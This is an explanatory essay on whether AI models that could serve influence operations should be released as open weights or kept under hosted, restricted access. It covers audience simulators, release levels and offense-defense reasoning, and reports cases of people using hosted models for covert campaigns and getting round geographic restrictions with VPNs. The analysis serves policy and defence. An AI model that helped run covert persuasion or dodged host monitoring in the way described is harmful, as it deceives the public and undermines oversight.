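# Open release versus restricted access for models that could be misused for influence operations

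## The models, the campaigns and the ways to release a model

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does while hiding who is behind it. Governments, politicians and hired firms have run such operations, and some now use artificial intelligence (AI) models to write the messages or predict how an audience will react to them. The developer of such a model has to decide who may use it. Some people favour publishing the model for anyone to download, with a public warning about its dangers. Others would restrict access so that the developer can monitor users and refuse some of them, or release the model in stages as evidence about its risks comes in. The argument became prominent in 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, and it matters more now that far more capable models are free to download.

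### What counts as an influence operation

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target ...". A campaign that spreads only true statements still counts if it conceals who is behind it. Campaigns can also be domestic. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended a set of fake personas with links to Brazilian lawmakers. Some operations try to rouse people who already agree or draw attention away from an unwelcome story, rather than persuade anyone. A party that runs a misleading advert under its own name falls outside the definition.

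An invented example shows how a campaign usually runs. Suppose a mining company wants a province to vote down a law protecting its rivers, and wants to hide its involvement. It first studies which towns depend on the mine, which voters worry about drinking water and which are undecided. It chooses an argument, perhaps that the law will lead to job losses, and writes posts that seem to come from local people. It publishes them through accounts with false identities and tries to get real residents to share them. Then it looks at which posts spread and revises the message. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of whole campaigns, divides the same sequence into ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation.

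A content generator, meaning a model that produces text, images, audio or video a campaign could post, helps mostly in the middle of this sequence. The mining company could have one argument rewritten in a hundred voices without hiring a hundred writers. Goldstein and colleagues expected such savings. They also expected campaigns to become harder to detect, since investigators have often caught them through copied text or a foreigner's mistakes in idiom. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar real case, involving ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial government clients. They wrote their requests in Chinese and asked for English comments and pictures blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the results on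 X. The same users also used the model for a good deal of office work, such as formatting worksheets and polishing reports. Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no visible engagement.

An audience simulator is a model that predicts how people or groups will react to a message or a policy. A campaign can use one both before and after it writes its messages. Before posting anything, the mining company could use a simulator to predict which towns would respond to the argument about jobs, and afterwards it could compare the actual response with the forecast.

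Neither kind of model provides an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of generated posts in which some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to explain much of the difference. Goldstein and colleagues list four conditions for a propagandist to use a language model: someone must have built the model, the propagandist must have access to it, there must be a way to distribute the output, and readers must be open to it. A decision about release acts directly on access, and its effect on the eventual harm depends on the other conditions.

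### How audience simulators work

Three quite different techniques go by the name of simulation or prediction here, and they raise different worries.

An agent-based model simulates many artificial individuals. The modeller gives each one traits and a rule for how contact with others changes those traits, and the group's behaviour emerges from these interactions. Researchers use such models to study questions they could never test by experiment, as the Modeling Religion Project does for the growth and decline of religious belief.

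*IO Factory* is a hybrid, in which language models write the posts and choose the actions while a fixed rule governs belief. Each simulated civilian holds a value between 0 and 10 for, say, trust in public institutions. When a civilian meets a relevant post, the value moves by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is the post's persuasiveness as a language model judges it, τ is the civilian's trust in the source, u is how readily the civilian updates, and r is a discount for having seen the same post before. The term λ sets how fast beliefs change in general, d gives the direction of the change, and γ is the judging model's confidence in its reading. Because the terms are multiplied, the belief doesn't change if any of them is zero, such as when a civilian has no trust in the source of a persuasive post.

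Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of simulations with 10,000 civilians in each run, adding 1,000 covert operators to one run of every pair. Trust in public institutions fell 0.336 points further with the operators than without them. In a separate design, support for eating insects rose by an extra 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. Olejnik and colleagues state that these figures do not estimate real-world persuasion, and they could not, because the formula was built on the assumption that a persuasive post from a trusted source shifts belief. The simulation can compare routes and timings under that assumption, but it cannot test whether the assumption holds for actual people.

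Statistical predictors are conceptually simpler. They learn from records how to predict something unknown about a person, such as their next vote, from known facts such as age, district and past turnout. They don't simulate interactions between people, and they output a score or label for each person. *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026) describes plans with a similar purpose. One project was to gather at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective figures, with at least 1,000 key people under each label. For a tool like this, the records may be more useful to a campaign than the model.

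In the newest technique, a researcher describes a person to a language model, often using a real survey response, and the model answers as that person might. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) uses these simulated citizens to study how preferences about transport policy shift, and *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025) uses them to study vaccine hesitancy. Both papers caution against treating the output as the views of real people. The transport study warns that the model may exaggerate patterns in its training data, and the vaccine study warns that it may overgeneralise about groups underrepresented in that data.

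This third technique needs only a capable general language model and a description of the audience, so a developer who publishes such a model also publishes a content generator and a rough audience simulator, whether or not they intend to. *Generative Agents* (2023), an early paper on simulated people, named tailored persuasion among the risks and suggested that platforms hosting such agents log their inputs and outputs. This safeguard depends on a host, because someone who runs the model on a private machine can choose not to keep a log.

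### From internal use to open weights

A trained language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training, together with code to run them. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and people send requests to them, so the developer can log, refuse or end their use. Open weights means that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Definitions of "closed" vary. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), it means a model that people can reach only through an interface, whereas CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also counts models that nobody outside the developer can use. "Open source" is usually an overstatement, since most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code.

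Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from most closed to most open. The first level was fully closed systems, such as Google's image generator Imagen at that time. The next three were staged release, hosted access through an app or website, and access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The last two were downloadable weights and fully open systems, which include their data and code. In this scheme, vetting users is a separate choice that a developer can add to hosting or to downloads. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, use seven levels. They drop staged release, which is more a timetable than a level. They add a level for APIs that let customers fine-tune a model, or train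 it further on their own examples, and they separate fully open systems from those whose licence restricts use.

For the question of misuse, what counts is how much the developer can still do at each step.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can see | What the developer can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | All use | Everything |
| Hosted access, app or website | Answers from the model | Requests, answers and account activity | Safeguards, individual accounts, the model itself |
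| Hosted access, API | Answers inside their own software; sometimes fine-tuning | Requests and answers, but little of what the software does with them | The same |
| Vetted download | A copy, for approved users | Who was approved | Future downloads only |
| Open weights | A copy, for anyone | Downloads from its own page at most | Its own download page and future versions |
| Weights with data and code | A copy and much of what is needed to rebuild it | The same | The same |

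The main difference in the table is between hosted models and downloadable ones. A host can monitor use, limit it, ban an account, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a host can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. In the data-centre campaign, OpenAI saw the operators' requests and even their own reports on their methods. Its models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, and the company banned the accounts. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but the operators got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A host also can't see what people do with other models unless they mention it. OpenAI learned that another Chinese operation ran models on its own machines because a user asked ChatGPT to edit the operation's status reports.

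Vetted download seems an unstable compromise, because any approved user who holds the weights can pass them on. Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman still considers vetting a real barrier, but one that developers can't enforce by technical means.

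A developer that releases a model's weights keeps some influence over how the model is used, but no control. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. A licence can forbid certain uses, as Meta's did with military ones, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes.

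Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible, since a published model is of little use to people who cannot run it. They estimate that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, cost at least $200,000, not including servers. Many users therefore use open models hosted by another company, which can monitor that use even though the developer cannot. By contrast, a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. A campaign that wants short comments in bulk may not need anything larger, so the cost of running the biggest models is only a limited safeguard. Hosted models also come with a convenient interface, which makes them usable by people with no technical skill, including those with bad intentions.

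### Releasing a model and disclosing its risks

Publishing a model with a warning involves two separate decisions: who can use the model, and what to tell the public about its possible misuse (risk disclosure). A developer can release a model openly or restrict access, and can disclose the risks or not, and there are real cases of all four combinations.

| | Makers disclose risks | Makers do not disclose risks |
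|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) | Meta's Llama 4 (2025), in part |
| **Restricted access** | The models behind ChatGPT | GoLaxy's propaganda system |

According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights with a report that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Reassuring test results disclose less than a warning about influence operations would, but outsiders can learn from them what OpenAI looked for. Meta is also only a partial case. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of its 2025 open models against the company's own safety framework, but this is far from proof that Meta gave no cautions of any kind. The ChatGPT models belong in the lower left because OpenAI hosts them and publishes accounts of their misuse, though only after it happens.

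GoLaxy is a Chinese company with government ties. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, its "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates false personas. The public knows of the system because researchers disclosed documents about it, without GoLaxy's involvement. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) reports that the documents run to nearly 400 pages and suggest campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

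Comparing "open with a warning" to "restricted and silent" means moving diagonally across this table, which changes both the access and the warning. Suppose, for illustration, that opening the weights adds five units of harm and a warning removes three. The open model with a warning then does two units more harm than the restricted model without one, so restriction appears slightly better. But the best choice is the restricted model with a warning, which does three units less harm than the silent one and is left out of the diagonal comparison. If openness instead adds three units and a warning removes five, the open model with a warning does less harm than the silent restricted model, but only because of the warning, which the developer could have given without releasing the weights.

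If restricted developers already warn the public, as OpenAI does, the useful comparison is within the left-hand column. It measures the effect of access alone, known as marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The warning is then not an argument for openness, because it comes with both open and restricted models.

Simple addition may also be wrong, since a warning need not have the same effect in both rows. When the makers of a hosted model learn of a danger, they can quickly act on it themselves. If the model has been downloaded, social media platforms, journalists and readers have to respond instead, and the warning also reaches would-be operators who already have the file. Evidence that warnings helped with hosted models would therefore not show that they help with open ones.

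## The case for publishing openly with a warning

Two researchers who simulate religious belief gave an early and candid defence of publishing risky models with a warning. In July 2018 The Atlantic ran Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence Shows Why Atheism Is Unpopular*, an article about the Modeling Religion Project, which had just finished three years of work on agent-based models. LeRon Shults, who teaches philosophy and theology at the University of Agder in Norway, and Wesley Wildman, who teaches philosophy and ethics at Boston University, both said that people could misuse the models but still favoured doing the work in public. The models simulate audiences rather than write messages, and the two men's reasons apply to other audience simulators.

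### Models of belief and religious violence

The project aimed to let politicians try a policy on an artificial population first. A government expecting 50,000 refugees could add 50,000 newcomers to a simulated country, spend heavily on their education and see what happened, then rerun the simulation and spend the money on jobs instead. The simulated people's traits and beliefs came from real survey data, and the rules for their interactions came from social science.

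One of the models forecasts changes in religious belief. *The Ethics of Computer Modeling and Simulation* (Shults, Wildman and Dignum, 2018) explains that its agents became less religious as they mixed with better-educated ones. The team tuned the model on data from 11 countries in the 1990s, then forecast the next decade in 22 countries, half of them new to the model. The forecasts were up to three times more accurate than those of linear regression, a standard statistical method. A related model pointed to four conditions under which societies secularise: people have enough money and food, they are free to choose their beliefs, they welcome diversity, and they have some education in the sciences and humanities. Secularisation slows if any of these is missing.

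Researchers used another model to study when fear between two religious groups grows into violence. In the simulation, this happened most often when the groups were fairly close in size, with the majority below about 70 per cent, and when people saw the other group as a social threat or a source of contagion. They asked Monica Toft, a scholar of religious extremism, to compare the model with real cases. She found a close match with the 2002 riots in the Indian state of Gujarat, which killed more than a thousand people by official figures. The match is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Toft already knew the outcome.

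The violence model could be used to look for ways of calming two groups, as a government might want, or of frightening them. Shults said that because the team's code is always online, a person who wanted people to be more anxious about outsiders could use it to "ratchet up anxiety". Wildman thought the secularisation work likewise provided one recipe for speeding up secularisation and another for blocking it. The violence model seems more relevant to influence operations, because a covert campaign can make a minority look more threatening with messages alone but can't easily change how many people go to university.

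### The model of extremist groups

Wildman's most troubling example came from an older project. In *Stability of Groups with Costly Beliefs and Practices* (2011), Wildman and Sosis asked how groups that demand great sacrifices from their members survive. They simulated 20 such groups and 300 people, some of whom started out as members. Whenever a person met a group member, the person's inclination to join rose or fell, depending partly on the member's charisma and on whether the member behaved as the group's beliefs required. The person joined once this inclination passed a threshold, and a similar running score was used to determine when members left.

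The groups that lasted tended to have leaders who practised what they preached. Wildman later realised that a government could use this to decide which leaders to kill, and he told Samuel that the realisation had shocked him. The 2011 paper advised authorities to try to stop such people from gaining control of a group, but it didn't recommend killing anyone. It also set out what the model implied for leaders who wanted their groups to last. Its cautions covered the model's accuracy but not its possible misuse, so the finding was public for years before the warning.

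The finding is also usable without the model, since an official needs only one sentence from the paper to apply the criterion. The code may be harder to get than the finding, because an online catalogue of simulation models lists the code for Wildman and Sosis's paper as "not found". Keeping the code private would have done almost nothing about the danger that worried Wildman. The makers of an audience simulator therefore have to decide whether to publish what they learned by using the tool, as well as whether to release it.

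### Whether others would build the models anyway

Shults admitted that the work was social engineering and that he lost sleep over it. But he pointed out that others, such as the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, did similar work, and that bad actors would do it in secret and answer to nobody. "It's going to be done. So not doing it is not the answer," he told Samuel. He and Wildman concluded that they should work transparently and speak out about the danger.

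This argument assumes that others will build such models whatever Shults does, and that the public can check open work but not secret work. Showing that openness reduces harm also requires that the models help people who resist manipulation at least as much as people who attempt it, and that the warning helps people other than the person who gives it.

The first claim has held up well since 2018. GoLaxy, a company with government ties, has built a propaganda system of this sort in private. There is also plenty of academic work. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) reviews mathematical research on manipulating opinion, including methods for calculating how best to steer a population. *POSIM* (2026) presents a simulator of public opinion on social media, built with money from a national defence science fund. Its ethical statement describes the simulator as intended exclusively for academic research,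 but this doesn't bind the paper's readers.

It is harder to show that secret teams would have made the same discoveries without help from public ones. Wildman assumed that secret researchers in the United States had already thought of everything his team had, because they had more money and focus. But he added that his model might have been what "took them there".

The harm from publishing a model also depends on how soon a hostile agency would have built it anyway. If the agency would have taken two years, publishing today gives it a two-year head start, which is less harmful than it first appears but still does some harm. The benefit to everyone else could last longer, because the agency would have kept its own version secret and the public might never have seen one. On these assumptions Shults has a reasonable case, provided that somebody uses the published model for defence. The assumptions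 would fail if many teams reasoned as he did, because each would publish expecting the others to, and the agency would get a whole field's work years early.

### What outsiders can check

The 2018 paper on ethics is a good example of public scrutiny. Shults and colleagues propose that modellers say what they count as good and how they judge whether an action is right, and that they use scientific findings about human moral instincts to notice their own biases. Modellers should also spell out the values built into a model and think through its practical consequences. Each of the three authors did this for a model of their own and then commented on the other two.

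The exercise revealed problems. Wildman acknowledged that his simulation used a single leader to represent a whole group. It also did not account for how belonging to several groups at once tends to moderate people, or for the personal traumas that draw some people to extremism. He thought these choices partly explained why the model pointed so strongly towards removing leaders. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist then at Delft University of Technology, agreed that the result was not too surprising, depending on how the model handled a leader's influence. She also warned against reading the forecasting model as proof that education causes people to lose their religion, because the data could only show that the two are correlated.

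Wildman also criticised Shults, arguing that the forecasting model's design favoured one side of a fierce debate about whether religion does harm. Shults had openly written that it may be right to use such models to find out how to promote secularism. A minister who saw only the forecasts could not know about Wildman's criticism or Shults's view.

So publication did help people find faults. But these criticisms of the extremist-group model took seven years to appear in the 2018 paper, and the main critic was one of the model's makers. Critics can also examine a published model without learning who uses it. Wildman did not know whether anyone had used his published results to choose targets for drone strikes, because of what he called a "giant wall" between secret and public research. The people running a covert influence campaign would be hidden from critics in the same way.

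### What the professional codes require

The 2018 framework offers little guidance on whether to publish. Shults and colleagues present it as a way of thinking about ethics, not a guide to settling particular dilemmas, and they note that they have not dealt with open access to data. Their paper therefore largely omits the case for transparency that Shults and Wildman made to The Atlantic.

Professional codes have moved towards openness. Under a 2002 code, simulation professionals should document their studies and disclose a model's assumptions and known problems to "authorized parties", which suggests clients more than the general public. *Ethical Dimensions to Empirical Applications of Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Polhill, Borit and colleagues, 2025) builds on a draft code published in 2022 for agent-based social simulation. Under that draft, modellers should make all their code and analysis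 open and plan for unintended uses of the model.

These two instructions can conflict. A team that plans carefully for misuse might decide not to release the code, and the draft doesn't specify which instruction takes priority. The draft is meant as a starting point for discussion, so it has no enforcement mechanism.

A different proposal came from research on opinion dynamics, the study of how views spread through a population. *Social Depolarization and Diversity of Opinions* repeats its author's 2017 warning that models that become "too accurate" may end up serving companies, politicians and populist movements. The 2017 paper suggested that researchers use their models to help people recognise and detect manipulation, while the later one turns to reducing political polarisation. Researchers could follow this advice under any release policy, because it concerns what to build. It also addresses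 a weakness in Shults's argument, which gives no reason to expect defensive uses to appear by themselves.

### Equal access and responsibility

Galam (2025), in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in Opinion Dynamics*, goes further than Shults and Wildman in defending open access. Serge Galam, of the French university Sciences Po, studies how a minority view can become the majority view through ordinary discussion. In his model, people meet in small groups, everyone adopts the view that most of the group holds, and then they all form new groups. A group of four can split two against two. In that case a shared prejudice, which the members may not be aware of, decides the matter. If p is the share of people who support opinion A, and k is the probability that a tie goes to A, the share after one round is

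p′ = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6kp²(1 − p)²

The first term covers groups with four supporters of A, the second covers groups with three, and the last covers ties. Suppose every tie goes to A (k = 1) and A starts with 30 per cent support. A's share rises to about 35 per cent after one round, 43 per cent after two and 58 per cent after three. When k is 1, A wins from any starting share above roughly 23 per cent.

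Galam notes that the side heading for defeat could win only by changing conditions such as k. He leaves open how anyone would do that, but accepts that his work could become an effective tool for manipulation if someone found a way. He concludes that his duty as a scientist is to make his results freely available to everyone, and that those who use them are responsible for the consequences.

Equal access to a model doesn't guarantee that both sides benefit equally. The formula treats them alike, since swapping A and B doesn't change the mathematics, but real campaigns are less symmetrical. The people behind a covert operation know that a contest is under way and choose its subject and timing. Their opponents have to discover the campaign before they can use the same model against it. Defenders may also be slow to adopt such tools. Wildman doubted that he could ever persuade politicians to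 trust a model, although he hoped that policy analysts would manage it.

Unlike Galam, Shults and Wildman accept that they bear some responsibility. Wildman said he worked as both a modeller and an ethicist, which he called "the best I can do". But he holds that people should judge actions by their consequences. By that standard, publishing his results with a warning was right only if it led to better outcomes than the alternatives, and he couldn't know whether it had because he didn't know who had used the results. A warning may still be the honest thing to give, but whether it reduces misuse is a separate, factual question that the two men's argument doesn't settle.

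Warnings also vary widely in how specific they are. Wildman named a particular finding and the particular use he feared, but some recent statements are much vaguer. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026), which presents a simulator of opinion on social networks, warns of "targeted persuasion, misinformation amplification, or manipulation at scale". Six months later, *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) warned of "targeted persuasion or manipulation at scale". Both recommend ethical review. An investigator at a social media company would learn almost nothing from either statement about what to look for, so even if specific warnings turn out to work, vague ones like these may not.

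### Whether the models are strong enough to be dangerous

Neil Johnson, a physicist who models terrorism, thought the makers of the religion models were overestimating them. He told Samuel that removing one factor from a real society would not reliably slow or stop secularisation, even if it did so in the simulation, which he called "a cartoon of the real world". He was also unimpressed by the comparison with linear regression, because he considers linear regression a poor method of prediction. Johnson still found the research useful. He suggested treating a model's output as an opinion, like a doctor's, except that a doctor has usually seen many similar patients and the model may not be based on any similar societies.

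Other researchers in the field have raised similar doubts. *Minding morality* argues that nobody can trust a policy simulation that leaves out the relevant social norms, and that more testing alone would not fix this. *Panel on ethical constraints on validation, verification, and application of simulation*, on the website of the centre that Wildman directs, notes that researchers lack widely accepted ways of connecting social models to real data. Galam says that his model correctly predicted the French rejection of the European constitution and Donald Trump's victory in 2016, but two successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many of its other predictions failed.

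The extremist-group model is weaker than Wildman made it sound. Wildman and Sosis never tested it against real groups. They ran it 100 times and compared the leaders of surviving groups with the leaders of groups that died out. The survivors' leaders were more consistent in every run, and the difference was statistically significant in 87 per cent of runs. They were also more charismatic in 65 per cent of runs, but that difference was significant in only 8 per cent, not far above the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. Yet Wildman gave charisma a prominent place when he described the criterion in 2018.

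Samuel observed that if the models are weak, the ethical worry shrinks too. This is true of harms that need an accurate model, such as finding the message that will most frighten a particular town, but less so of harms that come from misplaced trust. An official who believed the extremist-group model could have the wrong person killed, and the model's inaccuracy would make that more likely. Weakness also reduces the benefits of openness, because a model that can't predict how people respond to propaganda won't help anyone defend against it. The objection therefore doesn't clearly favour publication or secrecy.

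### The wider case for open weights

Supporters of open weights also have reasons that don't depend on simulated societies. Open weights were debated again in July 2026, when a public letter supported them and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied. Three general arguments for openness are that it allows independent checking, supports research and prevents a few companies from holding too much power. None is specifically about influence operations, so each needs some adapting before it applies here.

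Independent checking works differently for language models than for the simulations of religion. A critic can read the code of an agent-based model and object to a rule, such as one that gives every group exactly one leader, but can't read a language model's assumptions about voters from its weights in the same way. Outsiders mostly learn about a language model by running it, which they can often do through hosted access. With the weights, they can also study its inner workings, test it without the developer's permission and see how easily further training changes its behaviour. These are real advantages, but using them takes much more work than reading a list of rules.

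Research provides a fairly strong reason to release audience simulators openly. Suppose a team uses a hosted model to simulate 1,000 voters, shows them a false rumour and repeats the experiment a month later with a correction attached. If the developer has updated the model in the meantime, the team can't tell whether the correction or the update changed the answers. A downloaded copy stays the same, so other researchers can repeat the test years later. But a campaign could also keep a copy and use it to compare its own messages.

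Restricted access raises a concern about power, because a handful of companies, and the governments over them, would decide who may use the most capable models and could use them covertly themselves. GoLaxy's system was already restricted, but this did not protect the public, because the organisation that controlled access was apparently the one preparing the campaigns. Open models at least let independent researchers study similar techniques, although they would not have revealed GoLaxy's plans, which became public through leaked documents. Open models would also give smaller groups without state backing some of the abilities that GoLaxy had to build for itself.

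## The case for restricting access

The case for restricting access rests on the claim that publishing a model often helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people who would try to stop them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out what determines which side gains more, soon after the argument over OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. Several teams had published similar text generators and defended doing so with ideas from computer security, where experts commonly publish the flaws they find in software. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these ideas did not carry over well to AI.

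### What decides who gains more

Publication gives attackers little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Publication also gives attackers little if they can't use the knowledge. Their ability to use it depends on whether they read and understand research, how much else they need besides the publication, and how easily they can adapt defensive knowledge for attacks, such as by studying a published detector to evade it.

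People of middling ability gain most from published research because they can apply it but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Where it lies depends on what the developer releases. Finished weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model, while a new scientific idea may mostly help experts.

Defenders gain little from knowledge they already have or can't use. Otherwise, the benefit to them depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to put into wide use. A company can change its website's code centrally, but other solutions require a whole population to change its habits.

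The framework deals only with deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the wider benefits of open science and accept that these could justify publishing even when it makes misuse worse.

They also reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good answer to Shults if the field can coordinate. It is less convincing for a single developer whose rivals will publish regardless, because holding back may then deprive defenders of a tool without denying it to attackers. Developers today are close to that position. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese developers have kept releasing open models since January 2025, and that these models now compete with closed American ones at lower prices.

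### States that can build their own

Restricting access can do little about a government that can build its own model, and GoLaxy's system suggests that China's government can. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this but warn against judging a release only by the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and computing power.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put the point into a formula. If q is how useful a model is to some group, and λ is the rate at which its members find an adequate substitute, then by time t a release has added

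ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability. The average wait for a substitute is 1/λ. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a state agency would wait six months, a fact-checking charity two years and a small firm selling covert campaigns ten years. One year after release, the agency has gained 14 per cent of the model's usefulness, the charity 61 per cent and the firm 90 per cent. Withholding the model would barely have slowed the agency and would have hurt the charity, but it would have kept the model from the firm. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much harm the firm does with a model and how much good the charity does, which the formula leaves open. If the state already has an equivalent model, withholding is worthwhile only for the misuse by others and the lasting harm that it prevents.

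Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Controlled access, meaning hosted or gated use, was the best policy in 18.3 per cent of them. That share rose from 2.5 per cent where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range to 38.2 per cent where it was in the highest. These percentages aren't probabilities. The overall share fell to 7.7 per cent when Commey narrowed the ranges of assumed values and rose to 32.3 per cent with wider ranges. The results still suggest that the case for restriction depends more on small operators than on states.

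### Why beliefs are harder to patch than software

A vendor can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think it reasonable to publish software flaws, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare.

In other fields, disclosing a danger does less to help people defend against it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks one building at a time. For some viruses, researchers cannot develop a vaccine, however many people know about the danger.

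Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can fix with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to abandon. Covert campaigns exploit a similar habit. A person who sees forty neighbours complaining about a river law will reasonably conclude that the law is unpopular, so the mining company from the earlier example only needs to invent those neighbours. Warning people to be suspicious could reduce the damage, but it might also make them distrust true information.

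Institutions are slow to change too. If fake comments flooded a public consultation, the government could demand proof of identity, but this would take time and discourage some real residents from commenting.

Detectors offer only a partial defence against generated fakes. Grover's developers published the model, a text generator designed to imitate fake news, partly to help detect such text. But when they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Some detectors are also impractical. Catching the fake chief executive might have meant monitoring phone calls and flagging many innocent ones.

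Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some defence is possible. Social media companies, for instance, can remove accounts centrally, although they employ so many researchers that they may have less to learn from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They describe the mechanisms involved but don't measure how strong each one is.

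### The factors applied to an audience simulator

Suppose a university team has built a simulator that predicts how people in one province will react to a political message, and must decide whether to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe's list can be applied to this simulator, though they did not discuss such a tool.

| Factor | The published simulator | How much is known |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would have it anyway | States may; a small firm could improvise one from a general language model, perhaps a worse one | Partly known |
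| Attackers share it among themselves | Files are easy to copy, but competing firms may keep an advantage secret | Unknown |
| Attackers can use it | Easy with a finished tool, harder with bare code | Depends on the release |
| It is sufficient alone | No: a campaign still needs messages, accounts and readers | Known, but not how much the simulator adds |
| Defensive use transfers to attack | Yes: the same forecast helps to rebut a rumour or to write one | Known |
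| Defenders would have it anyway | Large platforms could build one; a local newspaper probably could not | Partly known |
| Defenders already know of the danger | In general terms, yes; the particular weakness it reveals, perhaps not | Partly known |
| Defenders can use it | They must first suspect a campaign and guess its message | Unknown |
| More people work on defence | Some researchers might | Unknown |
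| An effective defence exists | Warning a vulnerable audience in advance might work | Unknown |
| The defence spreads cheaply | Platforms can act centrally, but residents must each hear and believe a warning | Partly known |

Many of the unknown entries depend on whether the simulator predicts real people accurately, since a bad forecast helps neither side. If it does, the outcome depends on who runs it. A simulator leaves no obvious trace in the posts it helps choose, so a platform would find it hard to tell that anyone had used one. Better forecasts wouldn't remove this advantage for attackers.

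The table shows that the team would be making a permanent decision without several of the facts it needs, though it doesn't show that publication would do more harm than good.

### Access without a copy

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers were wrong to focus on how much information to publish about a model, because no amount allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They released the model without the code needed to produce text, so users could not use it at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use.

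His alternative, structured access, relies mainly on the developer hosting the model and setting rules about who may use it and for what. Users can't escape the rules by altering the model, because they never hold the weights. When OpenAI hosted GPT-3, for example, it treated extracting keywords as generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged some uses individually, including writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules because it saw the requests. A host can also offer different users different capabilities and withdraw a single capability that later proves harmful.

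These controls work better for some models than for others. A content generator can refuse to write abuse about a named person because the request itself reveals the problem. Requests to an audience simulator reveal less. A health department and a covert campaign might both ask which of two messages will worry parents more, and neither request would show whether the sender intends to hide who is behind the message. The host would have to rely on checking who its users are and looking for suspicious patterns in the logs, and a careful operator could lie about its identity and disguise its activity.

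A company that hosts a model also controls who can use it. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* describes open weights as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. Restrictions can exclude the wrong people. For example, OpenAI refuses to offer its models in China, which excludes dissidents there as well as propagandists, and some of the propagandists gained access anyway.

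Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, so the company wouldn't have to. He also doubted that giving everyone a copy distributes power evenly. Each person can use the model but has no say over how others use it, and those who already have authority, money or data may benefit most. For example, an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss.

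This second argument applies well to audience simulators, because they work better with detailed data that governments have and activists usually lack. The proposal for outside rules is weaker, because a trustworthy body would have to write them, and in some countries the government that would supervise access also runs influence operations.

Outside researchers may also lose access. Shevlane suggested that they could send their analysis software to the developer, who would run it on the private model and return the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need access to the model, information about it, and enough time.

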